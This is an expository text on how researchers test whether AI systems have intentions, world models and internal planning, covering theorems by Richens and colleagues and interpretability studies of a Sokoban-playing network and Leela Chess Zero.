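They also tested GPT-4 by changing its prompt. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This is evidence that it had intended to get the user to seek help. In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to get the user to say "banana". GPT-4 stopped hinting once the user said it, but continued if the user said "apple" instead. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses the definition to build benchmarks that test whether language models have consistent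 intentions.

The test can wrongly attribute an intention. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the mention of C-4 shifted its priorities from being helpful to avoiding harm. The added sentence guaranteed that the user would know how to make C-4 whatever GPT-4 did, but it also named the explosive. A tester could separate these two effects by adding a sentence that names C-4 without saying that the user knows how to make it. If GPT-4 refused that request too, its original refusal would not be evidence that it had intended to teach the user.

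Ward and colleagues treated any meaningful change in GPT-4's reply as a change of policy. By that standard, even a thermostat would count as intending to warm the room, because it stops heating if we keep the room warm by other means. But the thermostat fails a test that changes what its action leads to. If someone rewires the heater to cool the room, the thermostat keeps switching it on. Changing what an action leads to is therefore a better test than guaranteeing the action's result, at least for systems that respond to the result directly.

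These tests don't establish how a system adapts. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) also intervenes on an agent's written reasoning in a text-based grid world, to separate the information the agent has from the information that controls its actions. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of agency on Kenton and colleagues' work but explicitly requires that an agent can represent how actions relate to outcomes. That requirement may add little for very adaptable systems, because Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that a system that adapts nearly optimally to enough changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

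## What success at many goals proves about a system's internal model

An agent that adapts well to many changes reveals what it expects its actions to do. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved this for an agent with a known utility function that learns about a change in its environment and then chooses a policy. The agent's *regret* is how far its average utility falls below that of the best policy. If its regret is low under a large enough set of changes, an outsider can work out an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's choices. If its regret is zero, the model is exact in almost all environments of the kind they consider.

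An experimenter can infer an agent's internal model by finding the conditions in which the agent switches from one action to another. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, illustrates this with a choice between two drugs. Suppose drug A works only against one strain of a disease, drug B works only against the other, and the experimenter controls how common each strain is. If the agent switches from B to A once A's strain makes up 40 percent of cases, it must be treating A as 1.5 times as effective against its strain as B is against the other, because 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 × 1. Other mixtures of changes reveal the rest of the model, including which variables affect which.

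This theorem covers only decisions that don't change the relevant parts of the environment, such as labeling an image, so the agent never has to think through a chain of consequences. Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result to sequences of decisions in 2025, according to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026).

### Goals made of many steps

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Each action in each state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. The agent is a deterministic policy that maps a goal and the history so far to an action.

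The simplest goals are conditions to meet now, at the next step or eventually. An observer can chain them into sequences and join sequences with "or". For example, a maintenance robot might have to repair a machine in a fixed series of steps, or else find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ up to depth *n* if, for every goal of that depth or less:

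P(the agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × the highest probability that any policy could reach

If the best possible robot would succeed half the time, a robot with δ = 0.2 must succeed at least 40 percent of the time. The theorem states that for any depth *n* above 1, the policy of such an agent determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P in the environment, with this limit on the error:

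|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

### Reading a probability from the agent's choices

The proof uses goals that offer two incompatible alternatives. Suppose a sticky door opens on 35 percent of pushes, and the observer gives a robot this goal: "Either turn left now and then have the door open at most *k* times in ten pushes, or turn right now and then have it open more than *k* times." The robot's first turn commits it to one alternative, and it must then keep returning to the closed door until it has pushed ten times.

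| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* | Best first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 91% | Right |
| 2 | 26% | 74% | Right |
| 3 | 51% | 49% | Left |
| 4 | 75% | 25% | Left |

An optimal robot switches from right to left at *k* = 3, so the observer estimates the probability as 3 in 10, or 30 percent. The switch comes at the median number of openings, which is always close to the number of pushes times the true probability. A robot with δ = 0.2 could also turn right at *k* = 3, because a 49 percent chance of success is more than 80 percent of a 51 percent chance, but it would have to turn left at *k* = 4, so the observer would estimate either 30 or 40 percent.

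More pushes give a finer estimate. Each push adds two subgoals, one for getting to the door and pushing it and one for the result, and the first turn adds one more. For the sticky door, the formula gives these limits:

| Pushes | Goal depth | Largest error if δ = 0.2 | Largest error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 17 points | 48 points |
| 100 | 201 | 5.3 points | 15 points |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 1.7 points | 4.8 points |

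If an agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent but keeps up that rate on very deep goals, its behavior still yields a fairly accurate estimate of the probability. Rare events are harder to estimate. If the door opened on only 1 percent of pushes, the error limit at depth 201 with δ = 0.2 would be 1.1 percentage points, so the theorem would no longer guarantee an estimate above zero.

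We can infer much less from goals that the agent must achieve with its next step. If the robot wants the door open immediately and pushes instead of pulling, we can infer that pushing is at least as likely to work. But the two probabilities could be 90 and 80 percent, or 2 and 1 percent. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent is optimal at all such goals, its policy puts no limit on any single transition probability. Their proof uses a world in which every action has the same effects, so any choice is optimal and every pattern of choices is compatible with every probability. An agent that only looks one step ahead therefore doesn't need a world model.

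### Extracting models from imperfect agents

Richens and colleagues tried the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, then ran a simplified extraction algorithm that used only each agent's policy. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. With goals of depth 50, the algorithm still recovered the transition probabilities with an average error of 3.4 points for the agents with the most training and 15.7 points for those with the least. Increasing the depth to 600 reduced these errors only to 3.1 and 15.5 points.

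The remaining error probably came from the agents' own estimates. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action 100 times on average, and estimating a probability of 20 percent from 100 trials gives an average error of about 3 percentage points. The agents had these estimates because the researchers had built them to learn a model and plan with it. The experiment is good evidence that extraction can work when the theorem's assumptions fail, but it doesn't show that a system without a built-in model would develop one.

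Later proofs relax the assumptions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows that a low average failure rate on the test goals is enough, even if the agent acts partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) also allows random choices if δ is below one half. Above that, an agent could choose between the two alternatives with equal probability every time, and its choices would reveal nothing about its internal model.

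### Agents that are competent at only some goals

A single failure rate is unlikely to hold for every goal. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, consider deterministic agents whose actions depend only on the goal and the current state. They prove that if such an agent is less than optimal, then for any δ below 1 there is some goal at which it does worse than δ allows. Small shortfalls can compound over many steps. If an agent completes a step 99 percent as often as an optimal agent would, and a goal requires 500 such steps in a row, its success rate falls to 0.7 percent of the optimal agent's. The earlier theorem can still be useful because its proof needs success at only *n* goals for each transition, but someone has to check that the agent succeeds at those.

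Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends on that transition alone. If the agent's choices on these goals are consistent with a failure rate of δ, they certify the transition, and the error in its estimated probability is at most:

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

In the experiments, this limit was 0.67 points at *n* = 100, compared with 5.31 from the earlier formula. The second term does not shrink as goals get deeper, so the advantage depends on a small δ. The test also requires the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, to check whether the agent's choices fit. An auditor can therefore use the test to check what an agent knows about a part of the world the auditor already understands, but not to certify knowledge the auditor lacks.

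Lu and colleagues applied the test to an agent in a maze with 625 states. When they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent fetched the key and reached the door by nearly optimal routes. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the test, the agent moved erratically and often got stuck in loops. This agent also had a built-in model, which it filled in from experience and searched for the shortest path. They make no claim about what an agent knows about uncertified transitions, because failure there could come from either bad planning or a wrong model.

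An observer who skips the check can extract a false model. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent does badly at a set of goals, someone can construct a different environment in which the same behavior would count as doing well. For example, suppose the robot at the sticky door turns left for every *k*. An observer who assumes the robot is competent will conclude that it expects the door never to open, although it may just have a habit of turning left. The street map that researchers reconstructed from the Manhattan taxi network's random routes was similarly misleading.

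### From an extractable model to a search

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that people use "world model" for many things, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one. To decide whether a system plans, we need to know whether an outsider can extract a model from its policy, whether the system represents that model internally, and whether it uses the model to search. The theorem answers only the first question.

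Suppose the robot at the door runs on a table that lists "right" for *k* from 0 to 2 and "left" from 3 to 10. An observer can extract the estimate of 30 percent from where the entries change, but the robot stores no probability and predicts nothing. Whoever filled in the table did the arithmetic. A large enough table could satisfy the theorem for every transition. But as depth increases, a table soon could not cover every possible goal, because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, as Cifuentes points out.

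An extractable model is still much stronger evidence than the utility function we constructed for the twitching robot, because the model has to match the real environment. Richens and colleagues draw the same contrast between their result and theorems that attribute beliefs and utilities to any agent with consistent preferences.

They also argue that a capable network's internal activity must encode the model, because the network computes its policy from that activity. The information must be somewhere in the system, but it could be spread out in a form that no simple probe can read. Levine makes the same point about the 2024 theorem, which does not show how the agent represents the model, or whether it does so at all. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) likewise measures how much information about its environment a successful agent must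 contain, but makes no claim about the form that information takes.

Nayebi proves that if an agent can't see everything but rarely fails, its memory must distinguish between situations wherever the test goals depend on the difference. Suppose two corridors look identical but only one leads to a charger. A robot that stores both as the same memory will sometimes make the wrong choice, so a robot that rarely fails must remember how it got there. The proof doesn't show how the agent stores the distinction or whether it compares possible routes.

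Richens and colleagues explicitly do not claim that an agent uses its model for planning. Their test goals require little planning. After the first turn, the robot only has to keep returning to the door and pushing. Cifuentes observes that the goals have no deadline, so an agent could do this by moving at random and would need to reason only at the first step. Success at a goal of depth 2,001 may therefore be evidence only that the robot can compare two probabilities, rather than plan 2,001 steps.

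*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici et al., 2026) proves that agents that achieve a range of goals given in language must have partial world models covering the actions relevant to those goals. Researchers can also supply a search that the original system never ran. In simulated or physical tabletop robotics tasks, using these partial models reduced the number of options a search had to consider and led to higher rewards than using full models.

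The 2025 theorem also covers only the environment in which the agent succeeds. An agent could predict both the weather and a barometer's reading without knowing that forcing the needle down won't bring rain. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to changes in an environment requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. So the limits Bellot and colleagues found on predicting behavior in new conditions still apply.

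The theorem partly connects the behavioral criterion to the mechanistic one. If a system succeeds at enough multi-step goals, its policy must contain accurate information about what its actions lead to, which any good planner needs. But the system could meet the theorem's conditions without an explicit search, a represented plan or a plan that causes its actions. Evidence for those has to come from examining the system's internals, as it did for the Sokoban-playing network.

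## A Sokoban network that learned to plan without being built to

Researchers have found unusually detailed internal evidence of planning in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into the wrong corner is stuck there. Even pushing a box onto a target can make the level unsolvable. Suppose one box is next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target blocks the corridor, so the player can never reach the second box. The player has to push the first box out of the way instead.

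In these experiments, a network earns 1 point for putting a box on a target and 10 points for finishing the level, and loses a fraction of a point with every step. This scoring can encourage the network to take the nearest reward, which will often make the level unsolvable.

### An agent with no model to search

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether a recurrent network could learn to plan if nothing in its design was meant for planning. The network has three layers, each of which keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board and updates them using the numbers for neighboring squares. It runs through all three layers three times before each move, and each pass is called a tick. It carries its numbers over from one move to the next.

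The training was model-free, and nobody gave the network the rules, trained it to predict the next board, or programmed it to search. As with the recurrent network trained on the two-step task, the training method doesn't settle how the trained network chooses its moves.

Guez and colleagues called their approach "behaviourist". They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly, and chose to look for three signs in behavior instead:

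- **Coping with new situations:** After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99 percent of levels it had never seen. An earlier agent with a built-in way of simulating future moves solved 84 percent. With seven boxes instead of the usual four, the new network's performance fell by only 3.5 percent.
- **Learning from little data:** After training on only 10,000 levels, the network did 6.5 percent worse on new levels than on those it had practiced. For a smaller version with one layer and one tick, the gap was 33.5 percent.
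- **Using extra time:** The researchers held the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. This improved its results on medium-difficulty levels by about 5 percent. A recurrent network without the grid layout did not improve.

The benefit from extra time is the most informative of these. The board doesn't change while the agent stands still, so any improvement must come from further computation, which a lookup table wouldn't do. But a network could use the time without planning. For example, it might need several ticks to carry information across the board, and then apply a rule of thumb without representing any future move.

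### Reading a plan from each square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network of the same design and examined its internal activity. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. An agent would meet the first and third conditions if it represented a plan that caused its actions, but the second also requires something close to search.

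They guessed that the network would store its plan square by square, and tested for two pieces of information about each square. *Agent approach direction* is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. *Box push direction* is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. Both depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label the squares only after the episode had ended.

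For each layer, the researchers trained probes on only the layer's 32 numbers for one square. They scored the probes by F1, which is 1 if a probe finds every case of a given answer and raises no false alarms. Depending on the layer, the average scores over the five possible answers were 0.87 to 0.93 for box pushes and 0.80 to 0.86 for the agent's own steps. Probes given the contents of the square itself, instead of the network's numbers, scored about 0.25. Adding the contents of the surrounding squares raised the score for box pushes to only 0.52. The network's numbers therefore contained a good deal of information about its future moves that a simple probe could not extract from the nearby squares.

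### Watching the plan develop

Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board and followed them from tick to tick. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they met. This resembles bidirectional search, a method that reduces the amount of searching because each half of the route covers only part of the distance. The network could also extend several routes in the same tick, since it performs the same computation on every square at once.

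The plans improved with time. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 ticks, the arrows predicted its later actions more accurately. They also built levels like the corridor example, with corridors of four lengths, and counted how many idle steps the agent needed to solve at least half of them.

| Length of corridor | Idle steps needed |
|---|---|
| 2 squares | 0 |
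| 6 squares | 1 |
| 10 squares | 2 |
| 14 squares | 3 |

We would expect this pattern if a route grows backward from the far end of the corridor and can affect the first push only once it reaches the entrance. The arrows showed this in examples with the longest corridors. The agent's planned path first led straight into the box, which would have blocked the corridor. When the route from the far end reached the entrance, the plan changed to push the box aside.

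Other examples suggest that the network evaluates its plans. In one level, it first planned to push a box through a short corridor, which would have cut the agent off from another box, and then switched to a longer route. In others, it planned to push two boxes to the same target and then redirected one of them. The researchers also changed the walls during play. When they blocked a planned route, the network found another in all five published examples, but when they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it adopted the shortcut in three of five. The researchers suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop looking for improvements.

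These examples are the weakest part of the case. The researchers designed the levels to make the plans easy to see and did not measure how often the network corrects a bad plan or abandons a good one. A plan could also change because later computation overwrites it, without any prediction that the plan would fail.

### Steering the agent by editing its plan

To test whether the network acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues edited them. They designed 25 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and 25 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. They rotated and reflected these to get 200 levels of each type. Without the edits, the agent chose the short route.

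To make the agent take the long path, the researchers added the activity pattern for "never" to the squares along the short path and the pattern for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long path. They edited the routes of boxes in the same way. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long path. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random patterns from untrained probes.

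| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random patterns succeeded surprisingly often, and their results for the agent's path varied widely, with standard deviations above 30 points. This may be because these levels offer only two routes, so any disturbance that spoils the short one may send the agent along the other. The strongest result is therefore for box routes in the third layer, where random patterns almost never worked. The effect on box routes in the first layer is much weaker. In the researchers' examples, the arrows along the rest of the route also changed to match the longer route, so the edits seem to have altered the whole plan, not just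 one move.

Edits could also replace thinking time. The agent solved none of another 200 corridor levels without idle steps, but most when given enough. Adding the pattern for "the agent will step into the corridor" to the entrance square also made it solve levels it would otherwise have failed. This edit worked well in the second layer, where an edit for pushing the box aside did no better than a random one. In the third layer, the box edit worked much better than the agent edit. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network checks for conflicts between its plans in the second layer or just after it. These results are better evidence of evaluation than the drawings, because information about where the agent would walk changed where it pushed a box.

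The researchers saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. Copies with more readable plans solved more extra levels when given five idle steps. Many abilities improve early in training, so this correlation alone is modest evidence that the plans produce the benefit. The copies whose plans improved during idle steps were also the ones that solved more levels with those steps, which is more specific evidence.

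### Walking in circles to gain time

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained another network of this design and tested it on difficult standard levels. Their probe predicted over 90 percent of box moves 50 steps in advance. When they edited the plan for a box at random moments, the box went in the new direction 49 percent of the time. The figure rose to 82.5 percent when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success in any of them. Edits often failed when the new direction would have left the box stuck.

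The researchers also investigated why the agent sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Most loops begin within the first five steps of a level, and the plan at the start of a loop is less accurate than at comparable moments elsewhere (an F1 of 0.51 compared with 0.68). Making the agent idle for six steps at the start of a level eliminated about 75 percent of the early loops. When the researchers replaced loops with the same number of idle steps, the agent then made the same moves as it had after the loop for at least 30 steps in at least 60 percent of levels. The loops seem to give the network time to compute before it makes a push it can't undo. An observer who assumed the agent was trying to finish quickly would probably have taken them for mistakes.

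### How the network builds a route

A later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), found that 59 of the same network's 96 channels carry the plan. Each channel holds one number for every square. A high value for a square in a "box right" channel, for example, means that the agent will push a box to the right when the box reaches that square. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the number of levels solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37.

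The connections between these channels build the routes in four ways:

1. **Starting:** Boxes and targets raise the values on squares next to them.
2. **Extending:** A high value spreads to the next square in the same direction or, more weakly, around a corner.
3. **Pruning:** Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it, so that another can grow.
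4. **Choosing:** Different directions on the same square suppress each other until the strongest remains.

The researchers tested pruning by making the negative values at a wall positive. The network then kept a route that ran through the wall. To test how the network chooses between routes, they built a level with two equally good ones. Both were active at first, but one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. They found the same kinds of channels and connections in four other networks they trained separately.

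The connections that extend a route encode where a push will move a box, so they form part of a world model. The network was trained with a model-free method, but it uses this world model to choose its moves.

### Whether this is search

The network clearly represents a plan that causes its actions, but it is harder to tell whether it also searches. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. They could not find a value for each plan in the network's activity. The idle time a level required also did not match the number of positions that A*, a standard search program, had to examine. But A* examines positions one at a time, while this network extends many routes at once, so the comparison may have tested for the wrong kind of search.

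The level with two good routes comes much closer to search, because the network represents both routes and keeps one. Taufeeque and colleagues go further in the 2025 paper and call the network a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a learned system that optimizes for a goal of its own. That definition requires an explicitly represented objective, and the evidence for one is less clear. The values along a route act somewhat like a score, since targets raise them and obstacles lower them, but they don't include a penalty for each step. The network usually picks the shorter route only because it finishes forming that route sooner. When the researchers started it off with two partial routes, each two squares short of completion, it chose the one with 13 squares over the one with 7.

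The network is also an easy case. Sokoban has a small, fully visible board and no chance events. The network's layers have the same grid layout as the board, so it was natural to look for a plan square by square. It is much less obvious where to look in a language model. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in another type of network and in a simplified Pac-Man game, but they leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment. Even for the Sokoban network, the explanation is incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues can't say when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan.

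Guez and colleagues were right to suspect planning, but the behavior they measured could not rule out other explanations. The internal evidence was more specific, and researchers could also use it to fix a failure. On boards much larger than the 10-by-10 ones used in training, the network failed some levels because the values along a route faded before its two halves met. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights of the connections that maintain the routes by 1.2, and the network then solved a 40-by-40 level without further training.

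## A chess network that computes the winning move and plays another

Editing the Sokoban network's plan usually changed where the player went. In a chess network, researchers have found a form of look-ahead that still works in positions where the network plays a losing move.

### Three kinds of chess player

Stockfish 16, one of the strongest chess engines, searches explicitly. It plays out many possible sequences of moves, uses a small neural network to evaluate the positions they lead to, and picks the move with the best prospects.

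Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a transformer to imitate Stockfish's evaluations without its search. They took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position, which gave 15.3 billion estimates. Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict these estimates. To choose a move, a short program runs the network on every legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. Almost every new game includes positions that were not in the training data, so the network can't just be looking up stored answers. In fast games against people on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level.

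The third player is Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, an open-source engine modeled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. The full engine combines a tree search with a neural network that has two main outputs. The policy output gives each legal move a probability, and the value output estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The network can play without the search by making the move with the highest policy probability.

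Ruoss and colleagues compared these players and several others in a tournament and on 10,000 puzzles. A puzzle counted as solved only if the player found the whole sequence of winning moves.

| Player | Tree search | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | Yes | 2935 | 100.0% |
| Leela, full engine | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| AlphaZero, full engine | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
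| Transformer trained on Stockfish's estimates | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, policy network only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |

By the usual rating formula, Stockfish would score about 97 percent against the transformer, so the best results in this group came from search. But AlphaZero with a tree search solved almost the same share of puzzles as the transformer without one. The transformer and Leela's policy network had nearly equal ratings, although the transformer learned from Stockfish's estimates and Leela's network learned from the results of Leela's own searches. We can't tell from the ratings or puzzle scores whether a network looks ahead internally.

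The transformer's play also involves a search one move deep. The program around it generates every legal move, scores each one and picks the best, but never plays out the opponent's replies.

How a player finishes a won game is a better clue to whether it plans than how strong it is. In one position, a smaller version of the transformer could have forced checkmate in three moves but played a check that led to mate in five. The training data scored every forced mate at 100 percent, and the network had no record of its earlier moves, so it could switch between winning lines without completing any. Although this looks like play without a plan, a search program that scored all forced mates equally might do the same.

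### Look-ahead inside Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined Leela's policy network without its tree search. The network is a 15-layer transformer that keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares. The researchers selected about 22,500 Lichess puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version of it did not, because such puzzles are hard to solve by rules of thumb.

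In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. If the network chooses the knight move because of the checkmate, its activity for h4 should affect that choice.

They tested this by activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a second board with one small change, such as an extra piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original board, replacing its activity for one square in one layer with the activity from the changed board. When they did this in layer 10 for the square where the third move would land, the log odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, which would lower a move's probability from 50 percent to 13 percent.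 The largest effect among the other squares, excluding the changed square and the first move's destination, averaged 0.55.

The second piece of evidence concerns how this information reaches the first move. Transformers have attention heads, which pass information between positions, here the squares of the board. One head in layer 12 often passes information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. Jenner and colleagues removed only that link, one of 4,096 in the head. In more than 10 percent of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a move's probability from 50 percent to 18 percent or less. Removing the head's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect.

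A probe identified the third move from the network's activity with 92 percent accuracy. The same kind of probe was only 15 percent accurate on a network with random weights, so the first probe could not simply have computed the move from the board position.

These results show that the network's representation of a future move influences its choice of the present one. They don't show that the network searches, because Jenner and colleagues studied only the winning line and did not test whether the network compares it with others. Jenner and colleagues also chose positions where look-ahead was especially likely, so the network may rely on simpler rules in ordinary play.

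In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the tests to longer sequences and found traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, the player's own fourth. The signal weakens with distance. Probes for the seventh move had low accuracy, though still higher than on a random network. The layer-12 head also carries information back from the fifth and seventh moves. It matters most when the line ends in checkmate, while another head in the same layer is more active in other positions.

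Cruz also looked for signs that the network compares lines, using 609 puzzles with two lines that were about equally good. Disrupting the activity for the third move of one line often made the network more likely to start the other. We would expect this if the network compares lines by where they lead, so it is closer to evidence of search than anything in the earlier study. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot show whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

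### A winning move that disappears

Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles that the network solved. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied puzzles that it failed. They used the logit lens, which shows what a network would output if its computation stopped early. They switched off all the layers after a chosen one and passed the activity at that point to the part of the network that selects moves.

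In one position, Black can force checkmate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen, which gives check. The network instead retreats the queen to c8, which loses. The layers are numbered from 0, and these are the probabilities of the two moves at different depths:

| Output read after | Capture on f1 | Retreat to c8 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 0.02% |
| Layer 5 | 66.5% | 0.01% |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 0.06% |
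| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Layer 14 (final output) | 5.8% | 37.0% |

The first few layers tend to favor captures of any kind, and this winning move is a capture, so the early figures are not evidence of look-ahead. Removing the link in layer 12 that carries information back from the third move gives better evidence, because it reduces the final probability of the capture from 5.8 to 1.0 percent. Look-ahead therefore still favored the winning move, but too weakly to make the network play it.

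The network's value output also evaluates the two moves correctly after they are played. It gives Black a 99.8 percent chance of winning after the capture and 0.3 percent after the retreat. A program that tried each legal move and used only the value output to choose between them would have found the checkmate.

Sandmann and colleagues call such positions *forgotten puzzles*. They found 8,648 by applying Jenner and colleagues' selection rules to puzzles that a middle layer solved and the full network did not. The same rules gave 23,601 solved puzzles, so forgetting is common in hard positions. They also required the network to give each of the player's later winning moves a probability above 50 percent after someone had made the correct first move for it.

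With so many layers to read from, one of them might show the right move by luck. The middle layers also play poorly overall. In a tournament between versions of the network cut off at different depths, the version that stopped after layer 13 had a rating of 1670, compared with 2268 for the full network. The last layer therefore corrects many more mistakes than it introduces. A correct move in a middle layer doesn't by itself mean that the network had solved the puzzle.

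Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. Intervening on the third move's destination square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. Removing the single link in layer 12 had a larger effect than removing all the head's other links in 61.6 percent of the puzzles. Probes identified the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent for solved puzzles. Part of this gap may come from the puzzles themselves, since probes on a random network also did worse on the forgotten ones. The interventions had somewhat smaller effects than in solved puzzles, but the network was clearly using the same mechanism.

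### A learned preference for safety

In 87.3 percent of the puzzles with forgotten moves, the winning line involves a sacrifice, and most of the correct first moves are checks or captures. The network plays a quiet move instead in 68.3 percent of cases. This suggested to Sandmann and colleagues that the network had learned a general preference for safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions.

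To test this, the researchers measured how the moves favored at each layer would change features such as the safety of the player's king and the threats against the opponent. Early and middle layers favored attack, and later layers gave more weight to safety. The researchers then altered the network's activity in layer 13 to give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, and the network solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles.

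Caution is probably a large part of the explanation, but that figure alone does not prove it. Most of the forgotten puzzles have aggressive solutions, so anything that makes the network more aggressive should solve some of them, whatever caused the original mistake. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change recovered 62.4 percent of the forgotten puzzles, compared with 34.4 percent of those that no layer had solved before. Changes in random directions helped much less. Sandmann and colleagues don't know how the network implements this caution, and they ran these interventions on only one network, although they found forgotten puzzles in several other versions of Leela.

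The tree search that Leela's policy network was trained to imitate would have favored the correct move in the forgotten puzzles. The network learns to match the share of the search's visits that each move receives. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on these puzzles, the correct move received 93.1 percent of the visits on average, and it received the most visits in 99.4 percent of the puzzles. The mistake therefore doesn't seem to come from the search undervaluing these sacrifices. These positions probably never came up in training, so the network applied a preference that had worked well elsewhere. This resembles the CoinRun agent's failure, except that Leela's network first computes the better move and then discards it.

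### What an external search adds

The full Leela engine can recover from these mistakes. Its search builds a tree of possible continuations, and at each position it follows the move with the highest value of this formula:

Q + c × P × √(visits to all moves) / (1 + visits to this move)

Q is the average value of the positions reached so far through the move, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. P is the probability that the policy network assigns to the move, and c is a number that grows slowly as the search continues. The search favors moves with a high P early on, but the second term shrinks as visits to a move accumulate, so the choice gradually depends more on Q.

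In the position above, the policy network ranks the capture on f1 fourth, so the search is likely to try other moves first. A move's value is the chance of a win minus the chance of a loss, so it ranges from −1 to 1. The retreat has a value of about −0.99, while the capture, once the search tries it, has a value of almost 1. With such a large difference, the search soon gives the capture most of its visits. The engine then plays the capture because it chooses the move with the most visits.

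When the engine can evaluate only one position, it plays the policy network's first choice. Sandmann and colleagues found that the engine solves the forgotten puzzles with enough search, but that the last layer increases the amount of search needed. If the engine used the probabilities from layer 13 instead, it would search the capture first in the example. On puzzles that the network already solves, the last layer reduces the amount of search needed.

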